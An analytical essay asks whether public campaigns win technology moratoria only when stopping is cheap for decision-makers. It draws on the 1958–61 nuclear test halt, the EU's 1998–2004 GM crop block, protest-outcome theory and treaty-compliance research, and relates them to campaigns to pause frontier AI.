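# Do Campaigns Win Technology Moratoria Only When Stopping Is Cheap?

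## The two halts and the meaning of "cost of restraint"

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, formal or only in practice, that whoever imposed it can later lift. Writers on protest often credit public campaigns with two moratoria: the halt in nuclear weapons tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept from late 1958 to September 1961, and the European Union's block on new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. One explanation for both is that stopping cost the decision-makers very little. If that is right and holds generally, campaigns win moratoria only where stopping is cheap. That would be bad news for campaigners who want to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones), because companies are investing enormous sums in it.

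### The nuclear test halt, 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Fallout from the tests frightened people around the world, especially after a 1954 American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protest groups formed in several countries. The best known American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), began in 1957 with newspaper advertisements calling for all countries to stop testing at once. In *Looking Back*, the historian Wittner calls the public concern that SANE and similar groups helped generate "a key factor" behind the moratorium.

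At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. Before offering to do the same, President Eisenhower agreed with the Soviet and British leaders to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva on whether a country could detect another's secret tests. The scientists reported in August that a network of 170 control posts could pick up atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). His negotiators would be ready by 31 October. He would extend the halt a year at a time only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making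 progress.

All three countries tested in the weeks that remained. The United States stopped on 31 October with its series unfinished, while the Soviet Union kept testing at another site after the talks opened. On 7 November Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests released him from his offer, but that he would keep to the halt "for the time being".

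The American commitment then weakened. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the one-year moratorium by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built the weapons, as Time reported. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would lapse in two days, leaving the United States free to test. He promised notice before any test and said weapons research would continue in the meantime. For the next twenty months the United States refrained from testing, though it had promised only to give notice. The American halt ended because the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Moscow had announced the resumption in a broadcast on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. President Kennedy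 ordered underground tests four days after the Soviet tests began.

### The European block on new crops, 1998–2004

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose genetic material scientists have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. To sell one in the European Union, a company needed approval under a 1990 directive. If member states disagreed about an application, a committee of their representatives voted on it by qualified majority, a weighted vote that a minority of governments can block. *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004), a memo by the EU's executive, the European Commission, that Times Higher Education published, reports that 18 GMOs had been authorised since October 1991 but none since October 1998. Another 13 applications were still pending when a new directive replaced the old one in 2002.

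Sources give two dates for the last approval, depending on whether they count foods or live plants. The chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004) lists the last approval of new GM foods in April 1998 and of live plants in October. The plants approved in October were two carnations, modified for colour and for how long they last in a vase.

The halt rested on political declarations, not a law. At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, the governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to "have any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended" until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. In a second declaration, seven other governments promised to authorise no GM product until someone had demonstrated that it did no harm to health or the environment. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om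 grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) contains both texts. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reports that the German minister, Jürgen Trittin, described the result as "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that". According to BioWorld, the Commission insisted that it had a "clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications, but one of its spokesmen told The Independent that there was not going to be "a sufficient majority for new products".

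The EU later denied that any moratorium had existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, as USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, and the halt continued for some months afterward. Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved a sweet corn called Bt11. Six governments had voted for it in April, six against, and three had abstained, and the rules let the Commission decide when ministers could not. The approval covered only imports of fresh and canned corn, not growing the crop in Europe, according to the Commission's press release in Times Higher Education, *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions*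 (2004).

### Cheapness as a precondition

According to the cost explanation, Eisenhower and the European ministers could listen to the protesters because they already had, or could do without, what the technology offered. The United States had a large stockpile and fresh data from Hardtack, its 1958 test series. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, expected the country to lead the Soviet Union in warhead development once the series was over, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian. Europe was home to some of the biggest seed biotechnology companies, including the German-French Aventis and the British-Swiss Syngenta, but Seifert argues in *The Transatlantic Conflict over Biotechnology and the Hegemony of Physical Risk* that Europe's farm policy gave it less reason than America to want more productive crops.

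The claim is that low cost was a precondition, meaning that no halt comes without it, though it does not bring a halt by itself. Governments could stop many things at little cost but don't, because nobody is pressing them to. A halt can be campaign-won, in the sense that it would probably not have come, or not then, without public pressure, and still have depended on low cost. Wittner could therefore be right about SANE even if the explanation from cost is also right.

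An activity that stopped even though stopping was expensive would therefore be evidence against the claim. Protest that failed for years to end an activity that was cheap to stop would not be, because the claim is only that low cost is necessary, not that it is sufficient. The two halts can't show whether low cost is necessary, even if stopping was as cheap as the claim supposes, because we could also see two cheap halts if low cost merely helped or was present both times by coincidence.

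### Two costs and how to count them

The cost of restraint is what the decision-maker expects to lose by stopping, and the cost of continuing is what they expect to lose by carrying on, such as allies, votes, sales or safety. A declassified 1958 memorandum, in a document collection hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD, compares the two: "the slight military gains appear to be outweighed by the political losses". OpEdNews attributes the judgement to John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. The cost of restraint was the military gains the United States would forgo, and the cost of continuing was the political losses, which the memorandum's author feared might end in the country's "moral isolation".

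People who argue about whether a halt was cheap are often talking about different costs. The loss may fall on someone who has no power over the decision. The weapons agencies stood to lose most directly from a test halt, and they objected in 1959, but Eisenhower overruled them. The company that made Bt11 sweet corn applied for approval in February 1999 and waited more than five years, without a vote in any committee. American agribusiness, Seifert notes, blamed the closed European market for massive lost sales. The cost of restraint, as defined here, includes such losses only so far as the decision-maker expects to feel them, for example through lobbying or a trade complaint, so a halt that ruins an industry can still be cheap for the minister who imposes it.

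The expected cost of a halt can also differ from its actual cost. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt, but it lasted almost three years, and costs can build up over that time. American intelligence officers judged in September 1961 that technical and military needs had been "a major factor of increasing weight" in the Soviet decision to resume testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). Only the expected cost can explain why a halt began. The actual cost is more relevant to how long the halt lasts and whether the original expectation was accurate.

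A loss may also be small in absolute terms but large relative to a rival. On 31 August 1961, just after the Soviet announcement, Kennedy (1961), in *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*, expressed confidence that the American stockpile was "wholly adequate" for defence. Five days later, with the stockpile the same size, Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, ordered new tests and gave continued Soviet testing as the reason. The first statement is only weak evidence of what he believed, since a president calming the public has every reason to call his arsenal adequate. Comparison with a rival can also make the cost of restraint negative. The 1958 memorandum credits Killian with a "persuasive case" that further testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one.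 If he was right, a halt by both sides, though not necessarily one by the United States alone, would have improved America's relative position.

The date at which the cost is measured also matters, because pressure for a halt can change that cost. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July 1958, with diplomatic pressure over testing growing, Eisenhower was inclined to tell the AEC that a political decision was probably coming soon, so it should add to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really needed. To the extent that the AEC did so, the prospect of a halt made stopping on 31 October cheaper than it would have been in July. Similarly, if a campaign persuades shoppers to refuse GM food, a government that blocks the food gives up fewer sales. By 2004 the biotechnology industry was cutting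 its investment in Europe, where most consumers did not want to eat its products, according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*.

The definition of cost of restraint settles two of these questions, since it counts only the decision-maker's own losses, and only those the decision-maker expects. It leaves open whether to measure them against a rival and whether to measure them before or after the campaign has had its effect, so anyone who calls a halt cheap needs to specify both.

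### The strong and the weak version

"Cheap" can mean two things. In the strong version of the claim, a halt requires the cost of restraint to be low in absolute terms, regardless of the cost of continuing. In the weak version, the cost of restraint only has to be lower than the cost of continuing.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Costs are in arbitrary units, and anything under 10 counts as low. Suppose stopping some activity would cost a government 2 and continuing would cost it 3. The government stops, which fits both versions. Now suppose stopping would cost 50 and continuing still only 3. The government continues, which also fits both. Then a campaign turns voters against the government and leads allies to complain, raising the cost of continuing from 3 to 60. The government stops, although stopping still costs it 50. This halt refutes the strong version, because 50 is far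 from low, but it is consistent with the weak version, because 50 is less than 60.

A campaign could also lower the cost of restraint. Suppose it leaves the cost of continuing at 3 but cuts the cost of restraint from 50 to 2, perhaps by ruining the market for the product, and the government stops. The strong version holds if we measure the cost of restraint on the day of the decision, but fails if we measure it before the campaign began, because stopping was expensive then and the campaign still won. A defender of the strong version who doesn't fix the date can claim either result as a success.

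The weak version risks being true of any decision, because anyone who infers the costs from the choice will always find that the chosen option had the lower cost. If a government halts something that looks very costly to halt, a defender of the weak version can reply that continuing must have looked worse. If the government continues despite huge protests, the defender can say the same about stopping. This reasoning also covers a family that moves house or a firm that settles a lawsuit.

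The weak version becomes falsifiable if both costs are taken from papers written before the decision, such as the 1958 memorandum. A president who stopped testing when his own estimates weighed against it would then be a counterexample. But the weak version would still put no limit on what a campaign can win. Enough pressure could outweigh any cost of restraint, so the advice to campaigners would amount to pressing harder.

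The strong version is the one worth testing because it rules something out. If it is true, protest fails whenever the cost of restraint is high, however large the protest grows, and one well-documented halt with a high cost to the person who ordered it would be enough to refute it. Its weak point is the threshold for a "low" cost. In the invented example, 10 was low by stipulation. For real halts, someone has to decide how much of an arsenal or an industry counts as little to give up before looking at which halts happened, because otherwise "low" will come to mean whatever governments were willing to lose.

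## The case that governments stop only what is cheap to give up

Research on three subjects provides the best support for the view that governments will stop only what they can easily give up, however hard protesters push. It covers how businesses in the American South responded to civil rights protest, why states mostly keep the treaties they sign, and which weapons governments have agreed to ban. None of this research is about technology moratoria as such, so part of the case rests on analogy.

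### Concession costs and disruption costs

Early research on protest mostly explained success by the protesters' numbers, tactics and aims. Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University looked at their targets instead, first in a 2006 article, *The Economics of Movement Success*, and then in a book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*. The book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (2010), argues that targets weigh two costs when deciding whether to give in to demands. The concession cost is what a target loses, or expects to lose, by doing what the movement wants. The disruption cost is what the movement makes the target lose until it gives in, for example through a boycott.

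When a movement demands a halt, the concession cost is the cost of restraint. The disruption cost is only part of the cost of continuing, because it excludes harm that would occur even without a movement, such as an accident. In the chapter *Federal Responses to Civil Rights Mobilization*, Luders counts conventional political leverage as a disruption cost, along with sit-ins and marches, and argues that other scholars have given that leverage too little attention.

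Each cost can be low or high, which gives four kinds of target. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set them out roughly like this:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out against the movement |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: gives the movement what it wants | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

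Only the accommodator gives in fully to pressure, and it has little to lose by doing so. A resister under heavy pressure becomes a vacillator, which offers something small and hopes that the trouble will stop. Applied to technology, this comes close to the strong version of the claim, because a government with a lot to lose from a halt would respond even to a huge campaign with a token concession.

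The theory also has a weak version, which is more favourable to campaigners. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, summarise Luders as saying that a movement must make the costs of disruption outweigh the costs of concession. In that case, a big enough boycott could succeed even when the cost of concession is high. The table can't settle whether this version is right, because it doesn't show which cost is greater when both are high.

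Luders found that farming and manufacturing were much less exposed to protest than downtown shops, businesses that depended on Black customers, and local branches of national companies, whose reputations could suffer outside the South. Conceding could also lose a business money, since a store that served Black customers at its lunch counter risked a boycott by white ones. But these sectors differed mainly in their disruption costs, so the finding shows that businesses gave way where protest could hurt them. That is weaker support for the strong version than a finding that they gave way where conceding was cheap.

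Biggs and Andrews tested the effect of protest on 334 Southern cities. Black students held sit-ins at segregated businesses in 66 of them between February and mid-April 1960, and by the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had desegregated at least one lunch counter. After adjusting for differences in local organisation, politics and economic conditions, a sit-in multiplied a city's odds of desegregating by nearly five. Desegregation was also more likely where opposition was weak. Two-thirds of the cities in Virginia had desegregated lunch counters by the end of 1961, but none had in four states of the Deep South. This suggests that how hard it was to give in made a large difference, as pressure did.

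How much a store stood to lose by desegregating also depended on what its competitors did. In Austin, the managers of two national chains, Woolworths and Kress, refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want customers to single them out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores desegregated at the same time, on a trial basis and without advance publicity. White customers can punish one store by going next door, but not if the store next door has desegregated too. A government asked to give up a technology is in a similar position, because it may lose a lot by stopping alone even if it would lose little by stopping together with its rivals.

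Most of this evidence is about shops, but Luders says in *Local Struggles* (2010) that he meant the theory to cover politicians too. Turner and De Fazio applied it to the 1968 government of Northern Ireland. Civil rights marchers there wanted fair access to public housing and an equal vote in local elections. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to cut off money if the cabinet did nothing about the vote, and warned that his government would impose universal suffrage if the cabinet refused it. Granting the vote would have angered the loyalists on whom the cabinet depended and given more votes to Catholics who opposed the cabinet. Both refusing and conceding would have been very damaging, and the cabinet vacillated. Its reform package of November 1968 dealt with housing, complaints and the extra votes that companies held, but left out "one man, one vote", and a ban on marches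 in Derry stayed in force.

William Craig, who ran home affairs, was the one minister who did not fit the model. He faced the same pressures as his colleagues but resisted throughout, and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio attribute his resistance to conviction and argue that the model needs to include ideological and emotional costs. They also mention another reading, in which Craig resisted out of calculation, to build a following among loyalists. A theory that allows both explanations could, like the weak version, fit any decision. Luders tried to avoid this problem by using internal documents, interviews and newspaper reports to find out what mattered to a target.

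### Why states keep the treaties they sign

Protest could make a government hold back, but so could a promise to other governments, and governments mostly keep such promises. In the 1990s a group of scholars took this as evidence that treaties work without much punishment of violators. They argued that states broke their commitments mainly because the terms were vague, the states lacked the means to comply, or circumstances changed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but denied that this shows treaties work without much punishment.

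Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district have probably switched to easier pieces. Until she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can learn little about the cuts from the number of mistakes.

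The same argument applies to treaties. States can choose from many possible agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking. Most of the agreements they sign therefore require little that they would not have done anyway. States gain little by breaking such agreements, so they comply without much threat of punishment. We should then expect a good record of compliance even if states would break any demanding treaty they signed.

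Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend in the years before. Depth is close to how much a government loses by holding back, but not identical, because a government might change its behavior a lot without losing much.

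They use a model of two countries' tariffs to show why deeper treaties need more punishment. Let $B$ be what a country gains in each period when both sides keep a treaty, and $G$ the extra gain from cheating for one period while the other side complies. Suppose the other side responds to cheating by dropping the treaty for $T$ periods. Then cheating does not pay as long as

$$G \le B\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T)$$

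where $\delta$ is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. With $\delta$ at 0.95, the figure they use, a two-period punishment costs the cheater about 1.85 times $B$, and a permanent one costs 19 times $B$. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, $B$ grows, but the temptation $G$ grows faster. In their example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut. Even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the numbers they picked, but the general pattern needs only that temptation outgrows benefit.

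Supporters of this view have some good examples from arms control. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was not building any. The Soviet Union could finish those it had begun, both sides could add missiles on submarines, and the agreement did little to stop either from improving its weapons. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts.

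Some treaties are harder to explain this way. The START agreements cut the long-range missiles and bombers they covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, but had no provision for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues admit that deep agreements with little enforcement exist. They add that these cuts may look deeper than they were because they are measured against the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. That is plausible for START, but revising the baseline afterward can make any deep treaty look shallow.

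### What selection does to a list of moratoria

The same reasoning applies to halts that campaigns are supposed to have won. Campaigners ask governments to stop many things, and governments presumably agree most readily where they have least to lose. If so, most successful moratoria will be on things governments could easily give up, and governments will have kept many of them without much trouble. These successes are therefore poor evidence that campaigns can stop something governments would lose a lot by giving up.

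Selection weakens the sceptic's case too. Suppose campaigns ask for 100 halts, 90 of them cheap and 10 costly, and win one in ten of each kind. The list of successes will contain nine cheap halts and one costly one, even though cost made no difference to a campaign's chances. Campaigners choose their targets, as states choose their treaties, and may rarely have pressed hard for costly halts. Any test of whether cost matters has to include the failures as well, and especially activities that were costly to stop and faced strong campaigns.

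Downs and colleagues also show how governments can enforce restraint even when it is expensive. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least several times the legal limit. States then changed the rules to require separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo. Compliance became almost perfect. One reason was that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Shipowners accepted the loss because breaking the rules would have cost them more.

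The theory of Downs and colleagues supports only the weak version, because it allows an agreement to demand a lot if the punishment for breaking it is severe enough. The strong version also assumes that nobody can punish a government severely enough to make it give up something it values highly. This is fairly believable for a great power such as the United States, which no outside authority can force to comply. A campaign has to work through voters, allies and the politicians' own consciences, and the main dispute is whether these can ever outweigh a large loss from restraint.

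Governments also have a motive for keeping punishments mild. Downs and colleagues argue that in trade, leaders agree to penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when an important industry demands protection. If governments think about a moratorium the same way, they will want it to be voluntary, short or easy to leave.

### Which weapons governments agree to ban

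Research on weapons law is closer to the question of halting a technology. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the law professor Sean Watts divides weapons into those that tolerate regulation and those that resist it. He looks at six properties: how effective a weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether medicine can treat the injuries it causes, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how notorious it is. Another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof, lists eight factors. According to a summary of her work by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), countries tend to resist banning a weapon that has proved useful, while weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately are easier to ban.

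Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the success of arms control depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, and feasibility depends on the social and political factors that affect whether a ban can work. Military value is the largest part of what a state gives up by accepting a ban, so their account implies that bans should hold best where the weapon is of little use.

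This again weighs a weapon's horror against its military value, though. If horror can offset military value, a sufficiently horrible weapon could be banned despite being useful, and public campaigns can affect how horrible a weapon seems. CNAS says campaigns by civil society groups can make a weapon more notorious and therefore potentially easier to control. The literature supports the strong version only if horror has never been enough to make states give up a weapon they badly wanted. Judging usefulness in hindsight can also mislead, because armies stop developing a weapon once they have agreed not to use it, and after some decades it may look useless because of the ban.

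In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) finds that weapons which act without human control have some features that favour regulation and some that count against it, but that uncertainty about how effective they will be tips the balance against regulation for the near future. A likely reason is that a state that bans an unproven weapon may be giving up a decisive advantage, even though nobody depends on it yet.

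### Predictions

If governments stop only what they can easily give up, the halts they agree to should be narrow. A government under pressure will stop the part of an activity it can best spare and continue the rest. SALT fits this pattern, since it froze one kind of launcher and let both sides build up elsewhere. A halt that covered the work a government most wanted to continue would be evidence against the position. A narrow halt is weaker evidence in its favour, because negotiators may leave something out for other reasons, such as inspectors being unable to detect it.

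If this position is right, halts should also begin just after a government has finished a round of testing or building and has the results, when it usually has least to lose by stopping. A halt in the middle of a programme, with the most valuable results still to come, would be hard to reconcile with this position. But a halt that follows a finished round is weak evidence for it if the government hurried to finish because it saw the halt coming, as Eisenhower was inclined to have the AEC do in July 1958.

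The position also predicts which states will agree to a halt. States with little at stake can sign without losing much, like Luders's conformers, who go along with whatever is customary around them. States that are ahead may even want a halt, because it preserves their lead. CNAS notes that powerful nations have historically tried to ban weapons that threatened to upset the balance of power. States that are behind and catching up can be expected to refuse. This makes it harder to explain a halt that needs the consent of two rivals, since they can't both be ahead. If both agree, either they measure the race differently, or one of them has misjudged it, or the one behind is getting something else in return, such as relief from protest or credit with other countries. The last explanation would support the weak version.

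Finally, if governments stop only what is cheap to give up, we should expect them to abandon a halt when it becomes expensive. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, describes how several arms control treaties have collapsed over the past decade under pressure from great-power competition, new military capabilities and worries about cheating. This roughly fits the position, because competition and new capabilities both raise the cost of restraint, although suspicion of cheating can break up an agreement even when that cost is low. The weak version also predicts collapse when the cost of restraint rises above the cost of continuing. It differs in expecting some halts to end because protest has died down, even if the cost of restraint hasn't risen, and others to survive a steep rise in that cost because the pressure has risen with it.

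## The case that campaigns create the conditions for a halt

The view that governments stop only what they can easily give up treats the cost of stopping as fixed before campaigners arrive. Its main rival holds that campaigns can make a halt cheap, for example by ruining the market for a product, and that they sometimes beat interests that still have a great deal to lose. The second claim flatly contradicts the strong version of the view. Whether the first also contradicts it depends on when we measure the cost.

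### Beating an industry outright

Charlie Harrison argued in 2023 that activists can overwhelm corporate interests. Harrison made this argument in two studies for the Existential Risk Alliance, a summer research programme, written to find out whether protests could bring about a pause in AI. One, on European protests against GM crops, drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading, a survey of six historians, and about ten more hours on research into social movements. The other consists of six short case studies, each based on a few hours' work, on nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, ozone-damaging CFCs, climate-cooling experiments, and GM crops again. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

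The GM seed industry was rich. By Harrison's figures, global sales grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, one of the dominant companies, was worth over $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Harrison also cites more than $140 million that biotechnology companies spent on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. They spent it in the United States, where no halt came, so it is weak evidence of what European campaigners had to overcome.

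Harrison denies that the campaigners had powerful allies in European farmers and firms that wanted to keep American seed out, which could have made the halt easier to win. Farmers did join the protests, but Harrison thinks they had important motives other than money, and finds no alliance between environmentalists and protectionists. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* supports this in part. It puts "big farming" on the pro-GM side, along with agrochemical companies, research institutes and some member states, and calls the campaigners' success "a rare achievement". *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* gives a more mixed account, in which the producers' coalition fell apart partly because of the campaigns and partly because its members' industries had different structures.

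If Harrison is right, European business did not secretly want the block. But farms and firms can oppose a halt even when they have little to lose from it, and the ministers who imposed this one may have had even less to lose.

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. Harrison originally measured influence as 100 percent minus the probability of a halt without protest. After a commenter pointed out that the halt wasn't necessarily certain just because it happened, Harrison changed the measure to the difference between the probabilities with and without protest. The halt could therefore have had a 50 percent chance or better without any protest, so even if we accept the estimate, it doesn't establish that campaigns won the halt.

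Mikhail Samin, who also wants to prevent AI that could kill everyone, objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies willing to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying". Samin added that policymakers had not seen any of the other technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness, and that AI was more like the railways.

Harrison replied that Samin was confusing what AI companies could spend with what they did spend. The technology sector spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, only part of it on AI, so Harrison thought AI lobbying was probably no larger than biotechnology lobbying had been. Harrison also pointed out that German energy companies had stood to make about €73 billion from running their nuclear plants longer, and that security advisers had resisted Reagan's arms control efforts in the 1980s. But Harrison conceded that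 AI might matter more strategically than any of the other cases.

The reply on lobbying is weak. Samin answered with a figure of $957 million for technology lobbying in the United States in 2023. The biotechnology companies' $140 million comes to roughly $25 million a year, so AI companies would have spent less only if they accounted for under 3 percent of Samin's total. Harrison was also writing when OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion, and AI companies have since grown far beyond those valuations. The German example is better because it concerns what an industry stood to lose rather than what it spent on persuasion. But the energy companies bore that loss, and a chancellor worried about the next election might have seen little of it as her own.

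### From campaigners to supermarkets to seed companies

A campaign may be able to succeed by reaching a seed company's customers, without beating the company itself. Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that research on social movements had paid too little attention to targets other than the state. Industries, like governments, have economic, organisational or cultural features that make them easier or harder to influence. Schurman calls these "industry opportunity structures" and considers them a primary reason the movement against GM food did so well in Western Europe.

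*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares similar movements against GM food in Britain and the United States. British campaigners effectively closed their market to it in the late 1990s, while American ones had a negligible impact. According to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a reader's notes on that article, the four largest food retailers had over 70 percent of sales in Britain but only 27 percent in the United States. Winning over four head offices therefore closed most of the British market. The notes also mention cultural differences, with American supermarkets more inclined to side with the biotechnology industry and American shoppers more concerned about price and more trusting of their regulators.

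British supermarkets were also exposed because they sold so much food under their own names. *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) explains that own-brand products made retailers more responsible for quality, and so more vulnerable to consumers' worries. A shopper who distrusts one branded biscuit can buy another in the same shop, but distrust of the shop's own label can spread to everything that carries it.

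In 1996, Monsanto and American trade associations told British retailers that they would not separate GM soybeans from ordinary ones. Retailers therefore could not offer customers a choice, and they began to receive worried letters. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* describes a meeting in September 1997 at which a biotechnology executive told Bill Wadsworth, technical manager of the frozen-food chain Iceland, "You are a backward European who doesn't like change." A few weeks later Wadsworth flew to Brazil and found a grower and a processor of non-GM soybeans. Iceland then told its customers that its food, unlike its rivals', was free of GM ingredients. The other chains received many letters and phone calls, and began to follow Iceland.

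Iceland was therefore spreading the campaign's message as well as responding to it, and it had a commercial reason to do both. By its own account, in *We really were doing it right on GM food*, it became in 1999 the first food retailer to guarantee that its entire own-label range was GM-free. Harrison dates the move to March 1998. Levidow and Bijman report that all the British chains had promised to exclude GM ingredients from their own brands by 1999. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and several others formed a consortium to buy non-GM grain. Shared standards also meant they didn't have to compete over whose food had the least GM content.

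The pressure then moved up the supply chain. Unilever and Nestlé, which made food for the whole continent, tried to exclude GM ingredients too, and German retailers told French farmers that they would not buy GM maize. American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation, though these totals don't separate lost customers from lower prices. In 1999 Deutsche Bank advised investors to leave agricultural biotechnology, predicting that GM organisms, once the main reason for optimism about the sector, would become "a pariah". That October, Monsanto's chairman, Robert Shapiro, apologised to Greenpeace for enthusiasm that could come across as arrogance. Some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the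 Future of Food*.

One product shows how much the market for GM food depended on the campaign. Sainsbury's had sold a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than ordinary tomato paste. Levidow and Bijman note that it drew no public criticism, even after protesters began to target Monsanto's soybeans. Sainsbury's still withdrew it in 1999, when it removed GM ingredients from all its own-brand food. Shoppers had been willing to buy the paste, so its withdrawal is hard to attribute to a fault in the product.

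This is good evidence that the campaign changed what GM food was worth to the companies that sold it. It is weaker evidence against the strong version, because supermarkets had little to lose. Non-GM soybeans were available from Brazil, and retailers mostly charged nothing extra for food made without GM ingredients. The seed companies had the most to lose, and they never agreed to stop. The campaigners had found companies in the supply chain that could stop cheaply, and the supermarkets' decision imposed the loss on Monsanto. A campaign can do this without the consent of whoever would lose most, but only if a buyer in between can switch to another product.

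The supermarkets also acted too late to explain why approvals stopped. Most large European chains and manufacturers dropped GM ingredients in the spring of 1999, shortly before the governments' declarations that June. But several countries had banned EU-approved GM crops in 1997, and the last EU approval came in October 1998. Harrison accepts that the supermarket campaigns only reinforced a trend that was already under way. The campaigns may have made it easier for ministers to declare the halt openly and keep it going for years.

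### Protest inside German drug companies

A decade earlier, a German movement against genetic engineering had changed companies' decisions without winning over their customers. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examines how the movement affected six pharmaceutical companies from 1980 to 1990: Bayer, BASF, Hoechst, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim. Together they made up about 80 percent of the research-intensive part of the industry. The evidence included 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, company documents, and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. The study ends in 1990, the year before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect, because Weber and colleagues wanted to see what protest did before national regulation.

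The usual explanations for a protest's success didn't fit. Activists had not disrupted the companies' operations, shareholders rejected the activists' resolutions, and consumers showed no objection to genetically engineered drugs already on sale. This is a problem for theories like Luders's, in which a target concedes because the movement is hurting its business. The executives fought the movement in public and in private, and one said public sentiment did not normally affect their decisions.

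The protests affected those decisions indirectly, by making it risky for anyone inside a company to support biotechnology. Scientists who returned from a laboratory in the United States did not want to do the same work in Germany. Some would not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it. Executives from the chemical divisions, who were competing with the drug divisions for money, could cite public opposition as one more reason to invest elsewhere.

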